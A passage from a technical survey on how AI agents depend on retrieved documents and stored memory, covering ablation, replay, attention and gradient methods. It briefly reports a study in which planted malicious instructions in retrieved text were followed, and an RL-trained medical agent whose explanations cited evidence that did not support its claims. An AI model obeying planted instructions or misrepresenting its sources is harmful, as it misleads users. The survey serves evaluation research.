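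Later work has kept much of this design. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same kind of linear model to individual tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out scoring, for example by scoring groups of sources before individual ones or by using a smaller model in place of the original. Smaller models matched the original model's scores less closely.

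A linear model cannot represent the fact that either of two documents would be enough. If we fit one to the ideal purchasing agent's log-odds for all eight subsets, without pushing small weights to zero, its weights equal the Shapley values above. The fitted model predicts that deleting one copy would raise the belief in B from 0.77 to 0.87, but the agent's actual belief stays at 0.826. Yuan and colleagues saw the same division of credit when they ran ContextCite on documents with repeated facts. The marked passage received about a third of the score it would normally receive for a fact stated once, while all the copies together received about the full score.

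Comparisons of ContextCite with simpler methods are mixed. On sets of documents with repeated answers, Liu and colleagues found that the documents leave-one-out ranked highest covered 14.4 percentage points more of the answers than a random ranking, while those ContextCite ranked highest covered 10.5 points more. Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite on one model to distinguish retrieved values from remembered ones and got an AUC of 0.507, about what chance would give.

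### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions and asked for an answer, a confidence level and a list of the passages it had relied on. They then chose one passage, preferably one that was necessary and that the model had listed, and had the model answer again after each of three edits: removing the passage, replacing it with one that didn't support the answer, and adding a second copy.

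To capture changes beyond the answer, they also calculated a divergence score:

divergence = 0.5 × change in listed passages + 0.3 × change of answer + 0.2 × change in confidence

The change in listed passages ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no passages in common, and the change in the answer is either 0 or 1.

| Edit | Share correct | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0 |
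| Remove | 0.285 | 0.632 |
| Replace | 0.270 | 0.637 |
| Duplicate | 0.585 | 0.074 |

Without any passages, the model answered 22% of the questions correctly. Removing the one chosen passage therefore eliminated most of the benefit of retrieval. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern on 100 questions, with its score falling from 0.69 to 0.48 after a removal and to 0.67 after a duplication.

Duplicating a passage left the share of correct answers unchanged for Qwen, but the model's behaviour still changed. In one case it gave the same correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5. In a test with 60 questions, divergence was higher when the copy came first (0.086) than when it came last (0.045).

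The divergence scores partly reflect the test method. A model can't list a passage that the evaluator has removed, so removing a listed passage automatically raises the score. If the evaluator duplicates a passage and gives the copy its own label, listing the copy instead of the original would also count as a change. Confidence is probably the more useful signal, since an ideal agent should be no more or less sure after seeing the same passage twice.

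Jain and Vedam also studied 51 questions for which the search had returned two necessary passages. They measured the drop in F1, a score for the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. Removing the first passage cost 0.205 on average, removing the second cost 0.186, and removing both cost 0.493. The effects were not additive, and a simple formula helps interpret them:

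interaction = drop without both − drop without the first − drop without the second

The interaction is positive when either passage is enough, because deleting one has no effect but deleting both removes their entire benefit. It is negative when the answer needs both, because deleting either one already removes that benefit. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses the same convention to compare search systems, with positive values for redundancy and negative values for information that emerges only in combination.

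By this measure, the average interaction in Jain and Vedam's experiment was +0.102, which points towards redundancy. In seven of the 51 questions, removing either passage alone didn't change the answer, but removing both made the model fail. These passages were substitutes for each other, even though the benchmark's designers intended the questions to require both. Jain and Vedam call them "complementary" and take them as evidence of joint necessity, but a model that needed both passages would have failed when either was removed.

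The passages were also more unequal than the averages suggest. Removing both lowered the score by only 0.046 more than the worse of the two single removals, so the worse removal must have lowered it by about 0.447. The two single drops add up to 0.391, so the other removal did not lower the score on average. For a typical question, nearly all of the drop came from removing one passage, sometimes the first and sometimes the second.

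The number of pairs to test grows quickly, and 20 documents already form 190. To run fewer tests, an evaluator can group documents that share an origin or state the same fact, then remove whole groups.

### What to put in place of the evidence

Every way of removing a document also changes something else about the prompt. Jain and Vedam acknowledge that their edits alter its length and the distribution of the model's attention along with its evidence. The main options have different side effects:

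| Edit | What it preserves | How it can make the prompt unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The wording of everything else | Moves later documents, and can leave gaps in numbering or references to a missing document |
| Blank placeholder | The document's position | Reveals that someone has withheld something |
| Neutral filler | Position and length | Puts text in a search result that no search would return |
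| Irrelevant document | Position, length and format | Can look like a failed search, or mislead the model |

In the supplier case, the ideal substitute for the inspector's report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so that the belief in B falls to exactly 0.20. A blank page headed "Inspector's report" may not meet this condition, because the agent could reasonably wonder whether the reason for hiding the report favours A or B. An irrelevant page about supplier A's prices might meet the condition for an ideal agent, but a real one could treat the extra mention of A as support for A. Even deleting the report is informative if the instructions still mention that an inspector has filed one.

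In experiments that compared different ways of editing the evidence, the choice of edit made little difference. Liu and colleagues measured a gain over a random ranking of 14.4 percentage points when they deleted documents and 13.4 when they replaced them with neutral text of the same length. They also kept each document's label fixed, so that deleting document 2 would not renumber document 3. On about 99 questions, Jain and Vedam replaced a passage with a random one, one similar to the question, or one similar to the original passage. The model answered 35.4% of questions correctly with each type of replacement.

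These were question-answering tasks with short outputs, and an agent that notices a strange gap in its files might behave differently. An evaluator can check for this by making the same edit to a document the agent has no reason to need. If blanking out an old invoice changes the order as often as blanking out the inspector's report, the agent is reacting to the blank itself. The evaluator can also repeat the test with a second kind of edit and put more trust in effects that appear with both.

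### Why weighting needs a standard

If removing an item reliably changes an agent's decision and the same edit elsewhere does not, the agent depends on that item, given the rest of its context. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence that the agent didn't use the item, because the agent may have had another copy, already known the answer, or shifted its belief without changing its decision.

Ablation can also measure how strongly an agent depends on an item, provided the evaluator chooses a suitable scale. The ideal agent, the double-counting agent and the agent that reads only the inspector's report all give that report the same weight, and differ only in how they treat the ordinary reports. Removing the inspector's report lowers each agent's log-odds for B by 2.94. On the probability scale used in the table of removals, the same change lowers the ideal agent's belief in B by 0.626 and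 the double-counting agent's by 0.484, which could be mistaken for a difference in how they weigh the report.

The ablation alone doesn't show whether 2.94 is the right weight. It is right here because inspectors are correct 95% of the time. If they were correct only 80% of the time, the right weight would be 1.39, and an agent that still moved by 2.94 would be giving the report far too much influence, but the ablation would produce the same measurements.

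Strong dependence on a source can be the fault an evaluator is looking for. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in retrieved text and ran ContextCite on responses that had followed them. ContextCite ranked the planted text, which the model should have ignored, as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. To judge whether an agent weighs each source correctly, an evaluator needs to know how reliable the sources are, which of them share an origin and what the agent should have believed beforehand. The evaluator then has to calculate how far each item should have moved the decision.

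## Ablation in agents that search and remember

An agent that works over many steps chooses some of its own evidence, so removing a document early in a run can change what it reads later. Suppose the purchasing agent's first search returns the ordinary report, its copy and a news item that mentions the inspector's name. The agent searches for that name and finds the inspector's report. The news item has no information about either supplier, but without it the agent might never have found the report that led it to order from B.

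### Fixed replay and free continuation

After removing the news item, an evaluator can use a fixed replay or a free continuation for the rest of the run. In a fixed replay, the later searches and results stay as logged, and the evaluator checks only whether the final decision changes. In a free continuation, the agent resumes from the point of removal, so it can choose different searches and receive different results.

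Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines the effect that each method measures. If *y* is the score of the logged run and *Y* is the score after a change at step *k*:

direct effect = E[Y | step k changed, later actions fixed] − y

total effect = E[Y | step k changed, later actions chosen again] − y

For an ideal purchasing agent, the news item has no direct effect on the belief in B, because the inspector's report is still in the context. But if the agent can't find that report without the news item, removing the item lowers the belief from 0.826 to 0.20, a total effect of −0.626. Fixed replay measures how much the final decision depended directly on an item, while free continuation also includes the effect of searches that the item made possible.

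An evaluator can also remove the news item from the log, replay the log up to the next action, and measure how much less likely that action becomes. A search for the inspector's name would be very unlikely without the item, so this test would detect the item's influence without running the agent again. It wouldn't show whether the search was worth making.

Fixed replay takes less compute and doesn't repeat actions with real consequences, such as placing an order. However, it can create runs that the agent would almost never produce, such as one where the agent searches for a name it hasn't seen. Mahale measured this problem in a simulated process where a later action usually copied an earlier one. When the earlier action changed, the process would have chosen the fixed later action only about 10% of the time. We can learn little about how the agent behaves from direct effects measured in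 such runs.

### Separating an effect from chance

As with single answers, the evaluator has to repeat each version many times, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports the whole distribution of outcomes. But after a restart, every later step can change by chance, and this can look like an effect of the edit.

Mahale illustrates this with a process of four steps, two of which do nothing. A retrieval returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values. In the logged run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change when an evaluator redraws one step:

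| Step redrawn | Later steps redrawn | Later steps redrawn, minus placebo | Logged randomness reused | Later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inert step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second inert step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column of results, a step that does nothing seems to matter as much as the retrieval. This is because restarting the run at that step also resamples the retrieval, which had turned out well in the logged run.

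We calculated the placebo column ourselves, using a control from *ReplayRCA* (2026). The evaluator restarts the run at the same step with the agent's original action, lets it continue with fresh randomness, and subtracts the result. To test a document, the evaluator would resume from the same step with the document still in place.

Reusing the logged randomness also gives inert steps an effect of zero, but the evaluator must be able to control how the model samples. Even then, an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was inert. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value, so changing the retrieval moves the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions and the two changes cancel exactly.

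### Documents that lead to better searches

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used free continuation to find documents like the news item. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted the documents the agent had read one at a time, each time keeping everything before the deleted document and letting the agent continue from there. They also gave each document alone to a model to see whether it improved the answer without further searching.

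One question was which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. An early search result identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention a party, so it was useless to a model that couldn't search again. The agent put her name into its next query and found the answer.

Across 23,322 observations, a document's value to the search agent had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its value when read alone. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the documents as "bridge" documents, which helped the search agent but not the model reading them alone. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones were about four times as likely to appear in the agent's next query as names found only in irrelevant documents (6.1% against 1.5%).

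The 35.7% figure probably overestimates how many documents the agent needed. The measure combines changes in the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns, so a document can qualify by saving one turn even if the answer stays the same. Deleting an irrelevant document can also change the next query by chance, and some of these changes will make the results worse. The researchers acknowledge that their scores for documents read alone were skewed. When they used the search system's relevance scores instead, the share fell to 27.2%.

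### Raw episodes and condensed lessons

Agents that learn from stored experience pose a similar problem, since a record of an earlier task can influence every step of a new one. Zhao and colleagues edited the stored experience, ran the agents to the end of their tasks and compared success rates. They used four memory frameworks:

- ExpeL collects raw episodes and condensed lessons before testing begins.
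- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works.
- ReasoningBank also updates as it works, but supplies only condensed lessons.
- G-Memory gives teams of agents a shared memory of both kinds.

The 13 models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine environments covered question answering, mathematics, web tasks and household tasks described in text. The researchers made these edits:

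| Edit | Raw episodes | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, remove the content | Keep the heading, remove the content |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key parts of the text |
| Irrelevant | Substitute episodes from unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks unrelated to the task |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute meaningless symbols |

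Agents depended strongly on raw episodes in most of the interactive tasks. On the ALFWorld household tasks, G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B succeeded 78.4% of the time. Replacing its curated episodes with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8%, but replacing its lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of episodes the agents had collected themselves reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

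Edits to lessons had small and inconsistent effects. With ExpeL and Claude Sonnet 4.6, success on HotpotQA was 53% without edits and between 47% and 56% with them. The gap between raw episodes and lessons also persisted across six Qwen3 models, even though each model wrote its own lessons and the larger models should have written better ones.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that raw episodes can be valuable. Adding them to the context raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.9% to 83.6% without training. In other papers, five memory systems with more elaborate designs had scored between 33.6% and 42.7%. However, a scripted expert produced the episodes, so their quality may explain the advantage better than their raw form does.

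A large performance drop after an edit can overstate how much an agent depends on the original content, because the replacement may itself do harm. In one of the irrelevant episodes that Zhao and colleagues show, the question asks where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". Copying that example would be worse than having none. Emptying the episodes is a cleaner test, and it often did similar damage in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet. But in G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B, emptying the self-collected episodes lowered the ALFWorld score by only 6.8 points.

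No edit had a clear effect on two benchmarks whose questions require several facts. These are the percentages of correct answers with ExpeL:

| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA, unedited | Edited | MuSiQue, unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 63–65 | 48 | 43–47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60 | 55–60 | 37 | 34–44 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' existing knowledge was enough to answer without past experience. But ExpeL's agents can search Wikipedia in question-answering tasks, so they may have found the facts there. An evaluator would have to turn off the search as well to tell these explanations apart. Each percentage comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

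### When ignoring a lesson is correct

Weak dependence on lessons, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a failing, is one only if the lessons should have influenced the agent. One of their example lessons advises the agent to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous. A capable model would probably do this anyway, so an ideal agent would behave the same with or without the lesson.

The researchers offer three explanations for the weak dependence: the lessons are often vague or wrong, the models are biased towards more recent parts of the context, and some tasks don't require past experience. They support the claim of bias by analysing gradients inside the models. Only this bias would be a fault in how the agent uses evidence. If a lesson is vague, the fault is in whatever wrote it, and if the agent can already do the task, there may be no fault.

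Some of the edits also left the lessons usable. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, error markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up the exact name is still readable, so an agent that follows the corrupted version as well as the original may be reading both carefully. Replacing the lesson with symbols avoids this problem.

Average success rates can also hide changes in behaviour. If a lesson helps with ten tasks and harms ten others, removing it leaves the average the same, even though the agent depended on it in all twenty. Zhao and colleagues found cases where ReasoningBank agents succeeded without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect from a cancelled order. A lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible, so the agent followed it and reported a visible total of $2,126.32. Without lessons, the agent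 opened the details and found the correct amount, $365.42.

With Qwen3-32B, the researchers attributed 62% to 79% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent can differ even with identical lessons. The failures are still evidence against the idea that agents simply ignore condensed experience.

A better test would include lessons that the agent needs and couldn't guess, such as an order code that supplier B requires. An agent that has this lesson but still omits the code is neglecting useful evidence. The evaluator should also include redundant lessons and false ones, and compare results task by task. The agent should depend on the order code, but removing a redundant lesson should make no difference. The agent should reject a false lesson whenever it can check it.

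Even this comparison can miss a useful check that didn't change the agent's plan. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the runs it came from and classifies what happens when an agent opens one of those runs. The agent may correct the lesson, fill in a missing detail, learn something new or confirm its existing plan. If it confirms its plan, removing the run may change nothing, even though the agent read it and had good reason to. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) lets agents consult their experience only when they need it, so low average dependence on that experience would be part of the design.

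### Dependence in a trained medical agent

Developers can train search agents with reinforcement learning before fixing their weights for deployment. If they reward only correct answers, an agent may learn to search and then answer from parametric knowledge. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested for this with three medical agents built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first learned by imitating examples. The other two had further training, in which one was rewarded for any correct answer and the other only if its citations also supported every claim in its explanation.

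The researchers then replaced the agents' search results with results for other questions, or with a message that the search had found nothing relevant:

| Training | Own results | Irrelevant results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Reward for correct answers | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Reward for correct, supported answers | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

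Irrelevant results lowered the score of the agent trained for correct answers by 5.18 points, compared with 16.62 for the agent trained to support its claims. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first agent largely bypassed its evidence. Its explanations are consistent with this, since 31.8% of its claims either lacked a citation or cited evidence that didn't support them, compared with 4.7% for the other agent.

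The larger drop is not necessarily an improvement. Both agents were about equally accurate with their own search results, so 10.88 points of the 11.44-point difference between the drops come from the second agent doing worse with irrelevant results. An ideal agent would notice that the results concern another question, then answer from its own knowledge or, if its instructions required evidence, decline. The prompt told the agents not to go beyond the evidence, but declining counts as a wrong answer when accuracy is measured, so we can't tell whether training made the agent more cautious or easier to mislead.

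The exact size of each drop is also uncertain, because the scores with the agents' own results seem to come from a different set of questions. They match the agents' averages on the full benchmarks, and 74.56% is not a possible score on the 800 questions used for the other conditions. Any mismatch between the two sets would affect all three agents, so it probably doesn't explain the large gap between them.

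### Dependence as a training target

Chen and colleagues rewarded support for claims and measured dependence afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, reward dependence itself. Their method, CIPO, takes the next action *a* from the log, which consists of the agent's next thoughts and search, and calculates how probable it is with and without access to the latest search results *E*:

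score = [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E masked)] / m

Here *h* is the earlier history and *m* is the number of tokens in the action. The mask prevents the action's tokens from drawing on the results directly but leaves the results in place, so the rest of the text keeps its position. This is a fixed replay of one action. When the researchers instead scored all the agent's remaining actions, its average F1 fell from 0.456 to 0.342, which they attribute to interference from later decisions and search results.

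The score rewards influence of any kind. If we average it over the actions the agent might take, before dividing by length, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the results. This is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it grows whether the evidence improves the agent's decisions or makes them worse. The effect is visible in the trained agents, shown here with 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models:

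| Reward | Runs using supporting evidence | Runs using irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 18.6% / 21.9% | 12.4% / 11.3% | 0.336 / 0.372 |
| Dependence | 43.8% / 48.5% | 31.7% / 28.9% | 0.393 / 0.430 |
| Both | 55.2% / 60.7% | 10.6% / 9.1% | 0.456 / 0.504 |

Training for dependence alone more than doubled the use of both supporting and irrelevant evidence. Adding the reward for correct answers preserved the increased use of supporting evidence while removing most of the increase for irrelevant evidence.

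Guo and colleagues summarize this pattern as "evidence selectivity", which is high when an agent relies on supporting evidence more than on other evidence. They describe it in words, but their values are within three points of a simple formula:

selectivity ≈ 100 × (S − I) / (S + I)

*S* and *I* are the percentages of runs that use supporting and irrelevant evidence. The 3-billion-parameter agent trained with both rewards had a selectivity of 66.7. Selectivity was 2.1 when the researchers masked random parts of the context to calculate the reward, and −20.5 when they masked only unhelpful evidence. Masking alone therefore doesn't teach an agent to be selective, and the choice of what to mask matters.

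Selectivity is a more useful target than total dependence, but these values come from judgments of what the agents appeared to use in the recorded runs. Quotations also inflate this kind of score, so an agent that had already chosen its answer could still do well on both the reward and the judgments by quoting search results in its thoughts.

In *CARE-3D*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reward evidence only if it makes the correct answer more likely. Their agents answer questions about indoor scenes after requesting evidence, such as an object's position or a cropped image, from a tool. The researchers replace the tool's output with a fixed placeholder and calculate how much less probable the correct answer becomes. They leave out the agent's reasoning, since it could still contain information from the masked evidence.

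Before this training, masking the evidence left the agent's answer unchanged in 103 of its 317 errors on one benchmark. After the training, the agent answered 47 of those 103 questions correctly. Any model that had improved overall would correct some of them, so to tell whether the evidence reward helped, we would need the same count for an agent trained without it. Adding the evidence reward to a reward for answers and format raised the score on the whole benchmark only from 62.6 to 63.2. A separate change that made the agent try neglected tools during training had a larger effect.

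Rewarding an agent for the gain in the correct answer's probability can favour bad weighting, as the supplier case shows. Suppose B is the reliable supplier and the evaluator removes the inspector's report. The ideal agent scores 1.42, as it did in the leave-one-out test. For the agent that counts the copy as independent, the probability of B falls from 0.543 to 0.059, so it scores ln(0.543/0.059) = 2.22. It scores higher because double counting made it so wrong without the report. It still scores higher when the average also includes the cases where A is reliable, with 1.71 against 0.91 for the ideal agent.

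Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the same model's attempts at the same question, and by not directly training the model to lower its probability under masking. The choice of replacement can still determine whether the training works. Using the output of a different tool instead of the placeholder lowered the final score from 65.7 to 21.2. Earlier tests of question-answering models found little difference between types of replacement, but didn't use the results to train the models.

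Rewards for supported claims can also be weighted too heavily. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of that reward, the agent's explanations covered more of the evidence that physicians considered necessary, but the agent's accuracy fell from 75.12% to 74.05% and it began to hedge.

If an agent was trained to raise a dependence score, a high score is only a weak sign that it uses evidence well, so the evaluator needs a test that wasn't used in training. Hu and colleagues ran such a test by editing the evidence instead of masking it. When an edit changed the correct answer, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.4% for the agent before reinforcement learning, but only from 56.8% to 55.9% for the trained agent. Edits to irrelevant evidence had almost no effect on either agent. To do well on this test, an agent must switch to the new correct answer when the evidence changes, and rewarding sensitivity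 to missing evidence doesn't guarantee that it will.

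## Attention, gradients and interventions inside the model

Deleting a document from the prompt can show that it affects a decision, but not how the model's internal computation produces the effect. An evaluator with access to that computation can record which parts of the context the model draws on, or block one route between a document and the decision while leaving the prompt unchanged. These methods sometimes explain why deleting a document has no effect, but internal measurements can miss evidence that the model used.

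### What an attention weight measures

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. For position *i*, a head calculates:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j W

The query vector *q_i* comes from the position that receives information, while the key *k_j* and the value *v_j* come from a position that supplies it. The query and key vectors have length *d*, and the matrix *W* converts the result into a form the rest of the model can use. The attention weights α_ij are positive and add up to 1. In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

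Each position contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so the weight alone doesn't determine what the position contributes or how much. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This is better, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel out, and a vector can be long without affecting the choice between supplier A and supplier B.

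Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract heavy attention regardless of their content. They usually include the first token of the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one explanation, that attending to a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when it has no useful information to add. Sinks often have short value vectors, so they can receive a lot of attention while having little influence, according to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). This does not always hold, since *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that even short sink vectors carry structured information, which acts like a constant added to the output at every position.

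Sinks can also appear in the middle of a context, where an evaluator could easily mistake them for evidence. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one input to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22, then like the first token. An evaluator can screen for them by checking whether a token's internal vector points in almost the same direction as the first token's.

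Attention weights are also hard to interpret because a position soon stops representing only its own word. After the first layer, the vector at the last word of the inspector's report can contain information from the whole report and everything before it. Heavy attention to that position in layer 20 could mean the model is using the report, the instructions, or a comparison of the two.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

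Researchers argued about these problems before transformers dominated the field. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process text word by word. The networks they studied had a single attention step near the end. They compared the attention on each word with two other measures of its importance: the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with small changes to the word's input, and the effect of leaving the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

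On film reviews, attention weights had an average correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving words out. Across all the datasets, their correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, in a simpler network that didn't mix information between words before the attention step. This suggests that mixing accounts for much of the weak correlation, and transformers mix information in every layer.

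Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks directly. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste". They found other weights that focused on "was" and gave the same prediction, so they argued that neither set could be the explanation of the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the altered weights. They argued that a decision can have several adequate explanations, so a second set of weights doesn't show that the first is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace had also found new weights for each review separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

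Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. To test whether the resulting weights were useful, they gave them to a simple network that looked at each word in isolation:

| Task | Equal weights | Simple network's own weights | Original network's weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
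| Anaemia records | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film review sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped in every task, so they contained information about which words mattered. The alternative weights did badly in three of the four tasks but matched the originals on anaemia records. Attention can help show which words matter in a text, but an evaluator can't assume that the word with the highest attention weight caused the decision.

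### Finding the heads that matter

Large language models have hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and averaging over all of them mixes useful signals with irrelevant ones, so later research has tried to find the heads that carry evidence. One group, known as retrieval heads, copies words from the context into the answer. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual way to find them. The evaluator hides a fact in a long irrelevant text, asks for it, and counts how often each head attends most to the token in the text that the model outputs next. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads usually make up less than 5% of all heads.

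The active retrieval heads change as the model writes. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each head separately for each output token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active per token on average, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28% were active at both. A fixed list of the most common retrieval heads would therefore miss many of those active at a particular token.

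Lin and colleagues also switched off heads that were active at each step. As they increased the number to 20, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though other heads began copying the hidden fact in their place. Switching off similar numbers of random heads or common retrieval heads did less damage. This comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which ones pointed to the token the model was about to write. Because other heads can take over, a head may have been carrying the evidence even if switching it off has no effect.

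Retrieval heads are most useful for finding evidence that the model copies. In the supplier case, a head might copy "B" from the inspector's report. The ordinary reports also affect the ideal agent's belief. But none of their words appear in the order, so they would receive a retrieval score of zero.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses a more general method, in which the evaluator learns how far to trust each head. One example asks for the length of an American football player's shortest field goal. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. The method gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source *s* as follows:

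score(s) = Σ over heads of θ_h × (attention from the response to s in head h)

The method fits its coefficients to predict the effects of random deletions in many training contexts. For a new response, the evaluator then needs only its attention weights. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that run many deletions for every response, even for models where average attention was a poor guide. However, because the method learns to predict the effects of deletion, it can have the same problems with repeated facts and remembered answers.

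Attention can also show that a model located the evidence and still answered wrongly. *SELFELICIT* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attention on each sentence over all heads in the second half of a model's layers, just as the model began to answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this average distinguished the sentences needed to answer a HotpotQA question from the others with an AUC of about 0.92, compared with 0.70 for the first half of the layers. The deeper layers attended much more to the needed sentences even when the answer was wrong.

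The researchers then put markers around the most attended sentences and asked the question again. The share of correct answers rose from 58.9% to 68.5%, whereas marking the whole context raised it only to 60.7%. The model had evidently located some of the evidence without fully using it. High attention to evidence is therefore a reason to suspect a problem after retrieval, but it can't show that the evidence affected the answer.

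### Integrated gradients

A gradient accounts for every route from an input to the output, including value vectors and later layers, so it can detect effects that attention weights don't show. But a plain gradient only measures the effect of a very small change to the input. If the model is given two copies of a report, slightly weakening one may not change the output.

Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline input, such as one with the evidence blanked out, and moving towards the real input in small steps. At each step, the evaluator calculates the gradient, then averages the results and multiplies by the total change in the input:

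IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

Here *x* is the real input, *x′* is the baseline, *F* is the output of interest and *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Suppose the ideal purchasing agent could receive each document at any strength from 0 to 1. Let *x* and *y* be the strengths of the two matching reports and *z* that of the inspector's report. One formula that gives the right log-odds of B whenever each document is fully present or absent is:

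log-odds of B = 2.94z − 1.39(x + y − xy)

With all three documents present, the plain gradient is 2.94 for the inspector's report and zero for each ordinary report. Integrated gradients give 2.94 for the inspector's report and −0.69 for each ordinary report. In this example, they match the Shapley values and have the same drawback when documents overlap.

The result also depends on the baseline. A blank vector may be unlike any input the model was trained on, and documents scaled to half strength don't occur in real prompts. If the baseline changes only part of a record, the result can measure only that part's contribution.

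### Low attribution for stored lessons

Zhao and colleagues found that editing the condensed lessons in an agent's stored experience often had little effect, and they used gradients to investigate why. They divided the prompts of ExpeL agents into instructions, lessons, raw episodes and the current trajectory (the record of what the agent has done so far on the task). For each attention head, they computed a score by multiplying the attention weight by the size of the gradient with respect to that weight.

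In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the lessons consistently scored low. Raw episodes had a moderate, stable influence, and the current trajectory dominated the later layers. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant or corrupted ones made little lasting difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a bias towards the local context prevents the models from using their lessons.

The scores fit this explanation, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers call their method integrated gradients, but their formula has no baseline or path, so the scores aren't guaranteed to add up to a change in output. It also discards the sign of the gradient, so it can't distinguish a lesson that supported the action from one that opposed it. For long prompts, they replaced the score with an approximation that uses gradients at the input and needs fewer computing resources, but they did not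 explain how this produces separate values for each layer.

An attribution score can also reflect something other than a lesson's content. When Zhao and colleagues emptied the lesson section but kept its heading, the section's score rose in the early and middle layers. They suggest that the model initially treated the empty section as potentially informative.

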